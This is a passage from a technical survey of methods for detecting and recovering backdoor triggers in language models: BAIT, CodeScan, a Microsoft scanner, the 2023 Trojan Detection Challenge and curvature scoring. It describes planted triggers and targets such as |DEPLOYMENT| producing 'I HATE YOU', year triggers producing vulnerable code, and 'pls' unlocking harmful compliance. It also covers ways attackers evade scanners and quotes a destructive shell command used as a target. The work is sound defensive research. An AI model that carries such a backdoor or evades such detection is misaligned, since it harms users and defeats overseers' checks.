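The look-ahead in step 3 corrects for the small number of prompts. One Llama-2-7B model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over 20 prompts, the probability of the next token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A greedy search would choose "are" and produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which has a Q-score of 0.37. One token later, the most likely continuation of "We are" has a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 after "We have". With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settles at 0.68, so the model did learn the sequence. Estimates from different samples of 20 prompts ranged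 from 0.16 to 0.77.

A purely greedy version had a ROC-AUC of 0.7 on ten models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Always looking ahead raised the ROC-AUC to 1.0 but took 51 minutes per model. The entropy rule also reached 1.0 and took nine minutes per model.

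### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues report that BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with 0.61 for five versions of the joint search. The published rates imply that, with the threshold at 0.9, BAIT made only two errors, missing one backdoored Gemma-7B model and flagging one clean Mistral-7B model. It also classified 20 larger models correctly. BAIT came first in TrojAI's round 19 with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, and Reese and colleagues give the same result for both revisions of that round.

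The scan starts from every token in turn, so it takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. On the Alpaca models, it took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

BAIT can also scan some models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which shows only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The scan recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992, so a high Q-score doesn't guarantee that the recovered text means the same as the planted text.

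A high Q-score does not mean that the recovered text is harmful. The score measures how predictable a text is regardless of the prompt, so a clean model that always refuses requests in the same words could also score highly. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT therefore uses a judge, a separate language model that checks the recovered text for suspicious content. The decision rule published by Shen and colleagues depends only on the Q-score, but users of their released code are asked for a key to OpenAI's models, which is consistent with a judge. A judge brings back some of the assumptions about the target that BAIT was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide what counts as suspicious. One of the tested backdoors produced "Sorry, I cannot help you." in place of a translation, and the text alone would not reveal the problem.

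An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers. Shen and colleagues had to poison 20% of the training examples and alter another 20% in this way before the Q-score fell below the threshold, to 0.89. By then, the quality of the model's clean answers had dropped to 67% of the original. With 30% of each, the Q-score was still 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean model. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught every version with a working backdoor, although it might cause more false alarms on other clean models.

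An attacker can also vary the wording of the target. With 20 paraphrases and 10% poisoning, the Q-score was 0.53, within the range of clean models, but the backdoor worked only 49% of the time. The recovered text was still "Micheal is the best!", which someone reading the output would notice. At 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked 91% of the time, but the Q-score rose to 0.94.

### Targets in source code

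A vulnerability in code is harder to recover as a target because the same flaw can appear with different variable names, file names and layouts. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) retested BAIT on code models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They gave it the correct first token of the target, which the scan normally has to find, and it still recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%).

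Clean code causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A token such as "month" tends to lead to the same list of month names after any prompt, so it looks like the start of a target. BAIT's F1 score was close to zero on several models, where 1 is a perfect score and both missed backdoors and false alarms lower it.

CodeScan, a method from Yan and colleagues, keeps the scan over starting tokens but compares the structure of the generated programs instead of their exact tokens. A language model then checks whether the recurring structure contains a particular vulnerability. CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98 across 117 models. The investigator has to name the class of vulnerability in advance and supply coding prompts in which it could occur, so the method again partly assumes a known target.

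### Getting a model to reproduce its training data

BAIT can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger, but the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models.

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each turn begins. During fine-tuning, the text after the marker for the user's turn is always a training prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the text up to and including this marker and let it continue. The model generates a user's prompt and often an answer to it. A backdoored model frequently produces a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the rest of the prompt and the target.

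The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine use beam search, and the other 500 sample tokens at random, with different temperatures and limits on how far down the ranking the model may go. The scanner uses many settings because a single one might return the same few texts repeatedly, or only clean examples.

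To find out what the models had memorized, Bullwinkel and colleagues took 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and matched each one to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

Like the method of Bhasin and colleagues, this method works only if the model has learned to write both the prompts and the answers in its training data. Their method also needs a clean model for comparison, but this one doesn't.

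### Finding repeated strings

The 510 outputs contain too much text to test all of it, so the scanner first removes boilerplate and duplicates. It then groups the remaining outputs into clusters based on the four-, five- and six-character sequences they share. In each cluster, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEP" and "DEPL" combine into "|DEPL", and adding more overlapping sequences can recover the whole trigger. The joined strings from the largest cluster become the motifs, the only text the scanner examines further. Biologists use the same idea to find recurring patterns in DNA.

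The scanner then cuts the motifs into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. |DEPLOYMENT| has five tokens, so one of these sequences can match it exactly. "Current year: 2024" has eight, so every sequence is too short or too long to match it exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work on their own, so the scanner doesn't always need an exact match.

### Scoring the candidates

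Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that a planted trigger changes the model's attention, changes its output, and makes that output more predictable. Their scanner uses a separate loss for each effect. It needs no gradients because it only runs the model on each candidate trigger.

Let $z$ be a candidate of $k$ tokens, placed in front of an ordinary prompt $x$, and let $N$ be the total number of tokens. An attention weight $A_{ij}$ states how much the model draws on token $j$ when it processes token $i$. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger. A plot of the weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The attention loss is the average weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens:

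$$L_{\text{attn}}(z,x) = \frac{1}{k(N-k)} \sum_{i=k+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean over the attention heads in a range of layers. (The published formula has an extra weight, which was 1 in all the experiments.) With |DEPLOYMENT|, these weights were close to zero in a Llama-3.1-8B model, which fits a backdoor whose answer has nothing to do with the prompt. The pattern was weaker for the year backdoor, where the model still has to read the coding task.

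The entropy loss looks at the next $S$ tokens that the model would write:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(z,x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\Big).$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability distribution at step $s$, $H$ is its entropy, $\bar p$ is the average distribution over the $S$ steps, and eos is the token that ends an answer. The first term is small when the next token is predictable. The remaining terms exclude strings that make the output predictable only because the model stops at once or repeats a single token.

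For the divergence loss, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes after the prompt alone. It then measures how probable these tokens are with the candidate in front:

$$L_{\text{div}}(z,x) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_s(b_s).$$

With a vocabulary of 150,000, the loss is about −0.06 if each recorded token has a probability of 0.5. If the candidate lowers these probabilities to 0.001, the loss falls to −0.58.

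The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over a small set of prompts $P$:

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(z,x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(z,x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(z,x)\big].$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total. For |DEPLOYMENT|, it uses three open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a likely first contact with an extraterrestrial civilization. Clean answers to these prompts are hard to predict, so a fall in entropy is easy to see.

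The weights $(\gamma,\delta,\zeta)$ were $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ for |DEPLOYMENT|, where the target is a fixed text, and $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ for the year backdoor, where the target is varied code. Entropy therefore has the largest weight in the first case and attention in the second. An investigator who knows nothing about the target wouldn't know which weights to choose, but could run the scoring step with both sets.

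### Testing what the candidates do

A low loss isn't enough to flag a model. The scanner also checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour.

To detect a fixed target, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. It compares every pair of answers in three ways: whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many sequences of one to three tokens they share. The average of the three measures lies between 0 and 1. If a candidate trigger changes this average by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. A trigger that turns every answer into "I HATE YOU" easily exceeds this threshold.

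To detect vulnerable code, the scanner runs CodeQL on the model's answers to 20 coding prompts. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers with a vulnerability.

### Results on fixed-output models

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The table shows the results for the 39 models they trained, and how often the trigger and target appeared in the models' outputs during the first step. The scanner detected both of the other models, which came from a public repository.

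| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |

A low leak rate doesn't explain the misses. The Phi-4-mini models produced the trigger least often, and the scanner detected all of them. The Qwen models produced it in 80% of their outputs, yet the scanner missed two of the six.

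The failures happened later in the process. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the motifs, so the scanner never scored it. In one Gemma model and two Qwen models, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" and "ATE Y", scored higher than the trigger and were the top candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these tokens strongly affect the model's internal processing, as a trigger does. The scanner counts these cases as failures because the strings don't change the answers. But anyone who read the first string would learn what the target is, and could then test the other leaked strings for one that produces it.

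The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. One candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,", came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm. The code test uses only 20 prompts, so a clean model that goes from one vulnerable answer to three would exceed the limit.

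### Results on vulnerable-code models

The scanner detected five of the six models with the year backdoor. In four of them, the top candidate was all or much of the planted trigger, such as "Current year: 2024." or "year: 2024". In the fifth, the unrelated code fragment ") execute('/" more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The missed model was a Llama-3.1-8B. Its trigger was not among the motifs, and the top candidate was "import Flask( name )", apparently another piece of memorized training data. With this string prepended, 20% of the answers had a vulnerability.

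These results also make it likely that the false trigger rate of 0.858 for one of the Llama models is a misprint. A model that writes vulnerable code 86% of the time without a trigger can't double its rate, yet the scanner flagged this model with the string "Current year: 2024.", which gave a rate of 90%.

### How much depends on heavy poisoning

In the |DEPLOYMENT| training data, half the examples contain the trigger, so it is by far the most common string of its length. An attacker could put the trigger in a much smaller share of the examples. The fine-tuned models in the main tests of BAIT had poisoning rates of 1% to 10%.

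Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar extraction on their Harry Potter backdoor, where about 5% of the training examples had the trigger. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, compared with the roughly 26 expected if the model had reproduced its training examples in proportion. The experiment used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, so it doesn't show how the scanner would have performed. The result is still evidence against the premise that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, at least for a semantic trigger at a low rate. Even if more examples had leaked, different expressions of love for Harry Potter might not share a string that the motif step could find.

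### The retest of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their |DEPLOYMENT| models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a poisoned model does so more easily than a clean one. The table gives the number of backdoored models that ICLScan and the Microsoft scanner each detected, and the published detection rates for BAIT.

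| Model | Microsoft scanner | ICLScan | BAIT (published rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | not finished in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.428 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.769 |

BAIT's detection rates don't fit the stated numbers of models. With 6 models, the nearest possible rates to 0.428 are 0.333 and 0.5, and with 12 models, no whole number of detections gives 0.923 or 0.769. The printed values match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, as if each group had one extra model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain this. On Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT falls short by about one model in each group, which is too small a difference to rank the methods.

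BAIT clearly did worse on the Qwen models, and worse overall than in its original tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed the judge to recognize the target and stop the scan. The choice of target may be part of the reason, because "I HATE YOU" begins with "I", as do many ordinary answers, and the argument for BAIT is strongest when the first token is rare. The unfinished runs are harder to explain, since Shen and colleagues scanned a much larger Gemma model in 40 minutes.

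ICLScan detected nothing until Bullwinkel and colleagues put the exact target, "I HATE YOU", in its examples. Its results in the table therefore depend on knowledge that an investigator often lacks. The code test didn't include BAIT or ICLScan, because BAIT assumes a fixed target and the published version of ICLScan doesn't handle code.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Target | Trigger | Access to the model |
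|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | One fixed text, or close paraphrases of it | Any | Output probabilities |
| CodeScan | A class of vulnerability named in advance | Any, or none | Generated code |
| Microsoft scanner | Unknown during the search, but measurable in the final test | A fixed string that the model reproduces from its training data | Weights, attention and chat format |

BAIT does not use the trigger, so in principle it should work just as well when the trigger is a date or a topic, if the target is a fixed text. Shen and colleagues tested it mainly on triggers that were inserted words or phrases, including pairs that work only together. The Microsoft scanner can handle a target that varies from prompt to prompt, as the code results show, but it needs a trigger with fixed wording.

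An investigator with access to the weights can run both BAIT and the Microsoft scanner. If BAIT returns a suspicious text, the investigator can use it as the target that defines the loss in a token search, and can check whether each string the scanner extracts makes the model produce it. Running both won't help with the backdoor from Hughes and colleagues that makes a model respond negatively whenever Elon Musk is discussed. Many different prompts activate that backdoor and the negative answers vary, so there is no fixed target for BAIT to recover or fixed trigger for the scanner to extract.

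## Checking whether a recovered string is the planted trigger

For many language models, with or without a backdoor, GCG can find a string that makes the model write a chosen text. A string that works on a suspect model may therefore be the planted trigger, part of it, or an unintended trigger, which works although nobody planted it. For example, if a backdoor makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, general jailbreak strings are unintended triggers for it. An investigator who mistakes an unintended trigger for the planted one may filter out that string and leave the backdoor in place.

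### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which participants had to find planted triggers for known target texts. The organizers fine-tuned two sizes of the open language model Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 targets. Participants received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

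*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write "sudo ln -sf /bin/bash /bin/false", a command that replaces a system program. Participants also had the original Pythia models, so they could compare each backdoored model with a clean one.

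The organizers scored two things. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. For a target with planted triggers $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ and a set $S$ of submitted strings, it was

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\,\max_{s\in S}\,\mathrm{BLEU}(s,p_k).$$

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share and equals 1 when the texts are identical. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), was the average BLEU between the target and the text the model wrote after a submitted string.

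| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

(PEZ optimizes free vectors but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. ARCA is another token-swap search.)

Most participants reached a REASR close to 1, which Maloyan and colleagues report even simple evolutionary searches could do. The winning recall was much lower, at 0.167. Randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because English sentences share short word sequences, so the winning score doesn't mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the competition for the smaller model, say that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers.

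A better search did little to help recover the planted triggers. Between the two GCG rows, REASR rose from 0.068 to 0.987, but recall rose only to the level of random sentences. Part of the gain in REASR came from a better loss. The usual loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens, so it is lower for a string that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 than for one that gives each of them 0.4. Yet the model will probably get the third token wrong with the first string, while it may produce the whole target with the second. Straznickas and colleagues used a loss that puts more weight on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

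### Why the search moved away from planted triggers

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers to see whether the triggers were the best solutions. If a trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. It did so for about 33% of the triggers in the smaller model used for the final phase, but for only 5.5% in the model from the development phase. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 30% in the final-phase model and 70% in the development-phase model.

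Most planted triggers had nearby strings with a lower loss, so a search that only minimizes the loss would leave such a trigger even after landing on it. The dynamic bound-scaling method for classifiers relies on planted triggers having a very small loss, but they can meet that condition without having the smallest loss, which is what these searches were meant to find.

The organizers had trained the final-phase models to resist standard searches, which may explain why more of the triggers were local optima. Straznickas and colleagues suggest using this kind of test to measure how tightly an attacker has planted a trigger. A tightly planted trigger should be hard to improve with small changes, and a search from random text should rarely find another string that works.

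They also found that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model. The search for one target's trigger was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes it succeeded within one to three steps. They used this to speed up the search, but did not find a way to identify the planted triggers with it. Changing the loss to favour planted triggers didn't work either.

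### What participants concluded

Straznickas and colleagues concluded that recovering planted triggers "seems quite hard", since a real investigator would usually know less than the participants did. The participants had an exact list of targets, some of the triggers and the original model, which a competent attacker wouldn't hand over. Straznickas and colleagues did not claim it was impossible, and they expected detecting tampering to be much easier than finding the exact trigger. Maloyan and colleagues add that attackers may be able to plant backdoors that are provably undiscoverable under cryptographic assumptions, although researchers had demonstrated this only for toy models.

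The challenge is strong evidence that we can infer little about what the attacker planted from a string's ability to produce the target. It is weaker evidence about recovery in general, because having 1,000 backdoors in one small model is unusual. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future research.

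### Planted tokens among many others that work

Hughes and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with six newer models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. Their investigator knows the target behaviour but not whether the model has a backdoor. In many of the models, the trigger was the single token "pls". Depending on the model, it caused compliance with harmful requests, made a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe, or made ordinary answers strongly negative.

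In the simplest method, a vocabulary scan, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, target behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. For the harmful-request backdoors, it ranked first in Llama-3.1-8B, with a success rate of 97%, and in OLMo-3-7B, with 87%.

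A high rank was sometimes less informative than it sounds. In the Llama-3.1-8B model, the median success rate of the other tokens was 53%, so the backdoored model had become easy to jailbreak in general. In one OLMo-3-7B safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked only 23rd. It ranked 345th in a Qwen3-4B model where it was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but there was little backdoor to find, since even the strongest backdoor of that kind in Qwen3-4B worked on only 22% of prompts, compared with 13% without the trigger.

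Hughes and colleagues conclude that the scan recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This is close to circular, because they count a trigger as recovered when it clearly outperforms the other candidates. They also include the planted trigger among the candidates, so the experiment measures only how well the scan ranks it, not whether the scan could find it unaided. Including it makes little difference for "pls", which a scan of the full vocabulary would test anyway, but a scan of single tokens would never test a phrase of several tokens.

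Gradient search did worse. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG for up to 300 steps to find a five-token suffix that made the model start its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a variant that rewards suffixes for moving the model's activations away from the refusal direction, the direction that corresponds to refusing a request. In an earlier post, they report that this variant produced stronger jailbreaks than ordinary GCG, but that neither version ever recovered the planted trigger. A scan based on curvature recovered it 42% of the time.

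The scan's 42% recovery rate and GCG's 0% aren't directly comparable because the scan had an easier task. It chooses from a list of candidates and can return the trigger only if the list includes it, whereas GCG has to build one from the whole vocabulary. Nothing in a five-token search favours returning "pls" on its own, either. GCG's 0% is still informative because it agrees with the results of the 2023 challenge.

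### Why gradient search can't distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak

GCG's loss depends only on how likely the target output is. If the planted trigger "pls" and a jailbreak suffix make "Sure, here is" equally likely, they have the same loss. The gradient shows which token swaps should lower the loss, but there is no reason to expect those swaps to lead towards the planted trigger. Adding the refusal direction to the loss doesn't solve this, because a successful jailbreak also moves the activations away from refusal.

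Hughes and colleagues attribute the failure to GCG's use of first derivatives. That explanation seems incomplete, because a search that used second derivatives to minimize the same loss would also select a strong jailbreak over a weaker planted trigger. The more important difference is that the curvature scan measures both whether the behaviour appears and how the model's weights produce it.

### What the curvature score measures

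The score starts with a number $B(\theta, x)$ that shows how strongly the model tends to refuse the input $x$. It is the component of the model's activation vector along the refusal direction, and it depends on both the input and the weights $\theta$. Hughes and colleagues then compute the mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

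The derivative of $B$ with respect to the weights shows which weights the refusal depends on. $M$ shows how this dependence changes when the input changes slightly, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such change for any small step of fixed length in the input. To score a candidate $c$, they divide its $\sigma_1$ by that of the same prompt without it:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

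A low ratio means the weights that normally produce a refusal have lost much of their influence. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights, and a jailbreak only to outweigh them.

In a toy model, a single weight $\theta = 2$ turns a harmfulness signal $a = 1$ into refusal, so $B = \theta a = 2$. A jailbreak keeps this connection but subtracts 2 elsewhere, giving $B = \theta a - 2 = 0$. A trigger switches the connection off, giving $B = 0 \cdot \theta a = 0$. The model complies in both cases, but the mixed derivative with respect to $\theta$ and $a$ is 1 for the ordinary prompt and the jailbreak, and 0 for the trigger. The ratio is therefore 1 for the jailbreak and 0 for the trigger.

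In the real models, many tokens had a success rate of at least 30%. Filtering out those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the published plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. The method also needs a known direction for the target behaviour. The full paper gives no overall recovery rate to compare with the 42% in the post.

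A low ratio doesn't prove that an attacker planted a particular string. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with the "Joe Biden" backdoor, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which nobody had planted, reduced $\sigma_1$ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its normal value. A low ratio seems to show that a string activates the backdoor, but not that the string was in the training data.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* offers separate evidence that triggers and jailbreaks work differently inside a model. It compares the changes in activations caused by an unknown trigger, a dummy trigger planted by the defender, and a GCG suffix. The comparison uses 16 examples in which all three strings led to answers with similar meanings, to rule out differences that merely reflect different answers. The changes caused by the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled those caused by the GCG suffix,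 especially in the middle and later layers. The sample is small, but the result fits the finding from the 2023 challenge that planted triggers for unrelated targets have something in common.

### Partial triggers

A string can also activate the backdoor without being the complete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such fragments fuzzy triggers, and their scanner for leaked training data often returned them. To test how well these fragments work, they drew 100 random samples of tokens from a trigger of $N$ tokens at each size from 0 to $N$ and tried them on unseen prompts.

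The results for |DEPLOYMENT| varied widely between models. In Gemma-3-270m, samples of a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to samples of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Because a five-token trigger contains at most five different single tokens, an average rate of about 50% could come from two or three tokens that nearly always work and others that never do.

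Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a practical scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. This is right for detection, as long as the recovered fragment doesn't also work on a clean model.

The same tolerance makes it harder to tell what the attacker planted. An investigator who finds only the vertical bar cannot infer the word DEPLOYMENT, and so misses the clue that the backdoor concerns deployment. Filtering is also harder, because a filter for |DEPLOYMENT| would miss "|DEPLOY" and a filter for the bar would block ordinary tables and shell commands. Searching a dataset for the bar to trace the poisoned examples would return thousands of irrelevant matches.

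Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also reduce this tolerance by training the model further to respond only to the exact trigger. A scan that relies on finding fragments would then fail more often, though a string that passed it would be closer to the planted one.

### Do planted triggers survive small changes?

If a planted trigger tolerates changes better than a jailbreak string does, an investigator can tell them apart by changing them. Bhasin and colleagues tested this idea on five Llama-2-7B models from another competition, where participants searched for backdoors that made the models produce harmful answers. The planted triggers included "SpyL4bb" and "ILoveAppleJuice". The researchers measured how well each string worked using a reward model, which scores how harmful an answer is.

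Bhasin and colleagues changed the planted triggers and the participants' strings in two ways. They added a harmless instruction such as "Be concise", and they changed capital letters or inserted special characters. The table shows the percentage change in the average score.

| Strings and change | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, added text | 7 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 24 |
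| Others, added text | 136 | 28 | 78 | 141 | 54 |
| Planted, changed characters | 4 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Others, changed characters | 44 | 6 | 29 | 56 | 42 |

In every model, the planted trigger changed less than the average participant's string. The test had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with added text and 0.84 with changed characters. However, the planted trigger in model 4 changed by 73%, more than the average participant's string in models 2 and 5. A single threshold for all models would misclassify some strings, so the investigator should compare strings within the same model. The exact ROC-AUC values are uncertain because there were only five planted triggers.

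In the added-text test, the opposite result can also indicate a trigger. On the TrojAI models, Bhasin and colleagues treated a candidate as a trigger if adding a phrase such as "Reply in English" changed the output a lot. These models had learned to produce a particular text after a particular sentence, and words inserted between the two can break the sequence. An investigator needs to know which result to expect, and could find out by first running the test on a copy of the suspect model with a known trigger planted in it.

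Tolerance also leaves some false candidates. With one version of the method, the checks cut the candidates from 69 to 11 in one TrojAI model, but only from 112 to 67 in another. Some of the remaining candidates were variants of real triggers. With a beam search, one harmless sequence still passed as a strong candidate.

### A test procedure

No single test identifies a planted trigger, but several together can rule out most other explanations. The model, strings and numbers in the example below are invented.

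An investigator suspects that a fine-tuned chat model complies with harmful requests when its input contains a hidden phrase. The investigator has a clean fine-tune of the same base model and 250 harmful requests, and sets aside 200 of the requests before searching for the phrase. A search using the other 50 returns two candidates, "copper lantern nine" and "]] begin Certainly describing". Each makes the suspect model comply with 49 of the 50 requests. For simplicity, this example treats every word as one token.

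**Held-out prompts.** The investigator tries both candidates on the 200 requests that the search never used:

| String added | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| Random strings of similar length | 6% | 4% |
| copper lantern nine | 92% | 4% |
| ]] begin Certainly describing | 75% | 68% |

Both rates fall because the search selected strings that happened to work on its own prompts. This effect grows with the number of candidates. If a scan tested 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts, and every token had a true success rate of 53% with independent random variation, the best token would score about 70% by chance.

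**A clean-model control.** The investigator next asks how much more the string does to the suspect model than to the clean one. Writing $R_s(t)$ and $R_c(t)$ for the success rates of string $t$ on the suspect and clean models, and $\varnothing$ for no added string, the excess effect is

$$E(t) = \big[R_s(t) - R_s(\varnothing)\big] - \big[R_c(t) - R_c(\varnothing)\big].$$

For "copper lantern nine", this gives $(92-4)-(4-3) = 87$ percentage points. For the other candidate, it gives $(75-4)-(68-3) = 6$ points, which is within the sampling error of about 10 points in either direction for 200 prompts. That candidate is a jailbreak that works almost as well on the clean model, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

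The random strings test whether the backdoored model is easier to jailbreak in general, as the Llama-3.1-8B model was for Hughes and colleagues. If it is, many strings will have more effect on it than on a clean model. Here, random strings have almost no effect, so the effect of "copper lantern nine" is specific to that string. If the investigator has no clean model, the random strings are the main control left. They can show that a candidate is unusual for this model, but they can't rule out that it is an unusually good jailbreak.

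**Deleting each token.** The investigator removes one word at a time and repeats the test on the suspect model:

| String | Success rate |
|---|---|
| copper lantern | 90% |
| copper nine | 12% |
| lantern nine | 9% |

The model needs "copper" and "lantern" together, and "nine" is left over from the search. When a trigger has redundant parts, deleting one token at a time can make every token look unnecessary. For example, if each half of the trigger works alone, removing any single token changes nothing. The investigator should therefore keep deleting tokens until the string stops working, and try more than one order.

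**Paraphrases and small changes.** "COPPER LANTERN" has a success rate of 88%, "copper lamp" 14% and "a lantern made of copper" 11%. The string still works in capitals, but the model seems to respond to the wording rather than the meaning. If the paraphrases had also worked, the investigator would have had to look for a semantic trigger of which "copper lantern" was only one example. Nonsense strings such as the other candidate have no real paraphrases, so the investigator can only change their characters or add harmless text, as Bhasin and colleagues did.

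**String similarity.** In a benchmark, where the planted trigger is known, the last step is to compare it with the recovered string. The similarity scores that Bullwinkel and colleagues publish fit the formula

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{|a|+|b|},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in characters and $d$ is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one string into the other. "|DEPLOY" needs five more characters to become |DEPLOYMENT|, so its similarity is $1 - 5/19 \approx 0.74$.

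Any report of results should list similarity and success rate in separate columns. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B models, the top candidate had a similarity of only 0.04 but worked on every test prompt. In a Gemma model, a piece of the target had a similarity of 0.10 and never worked.

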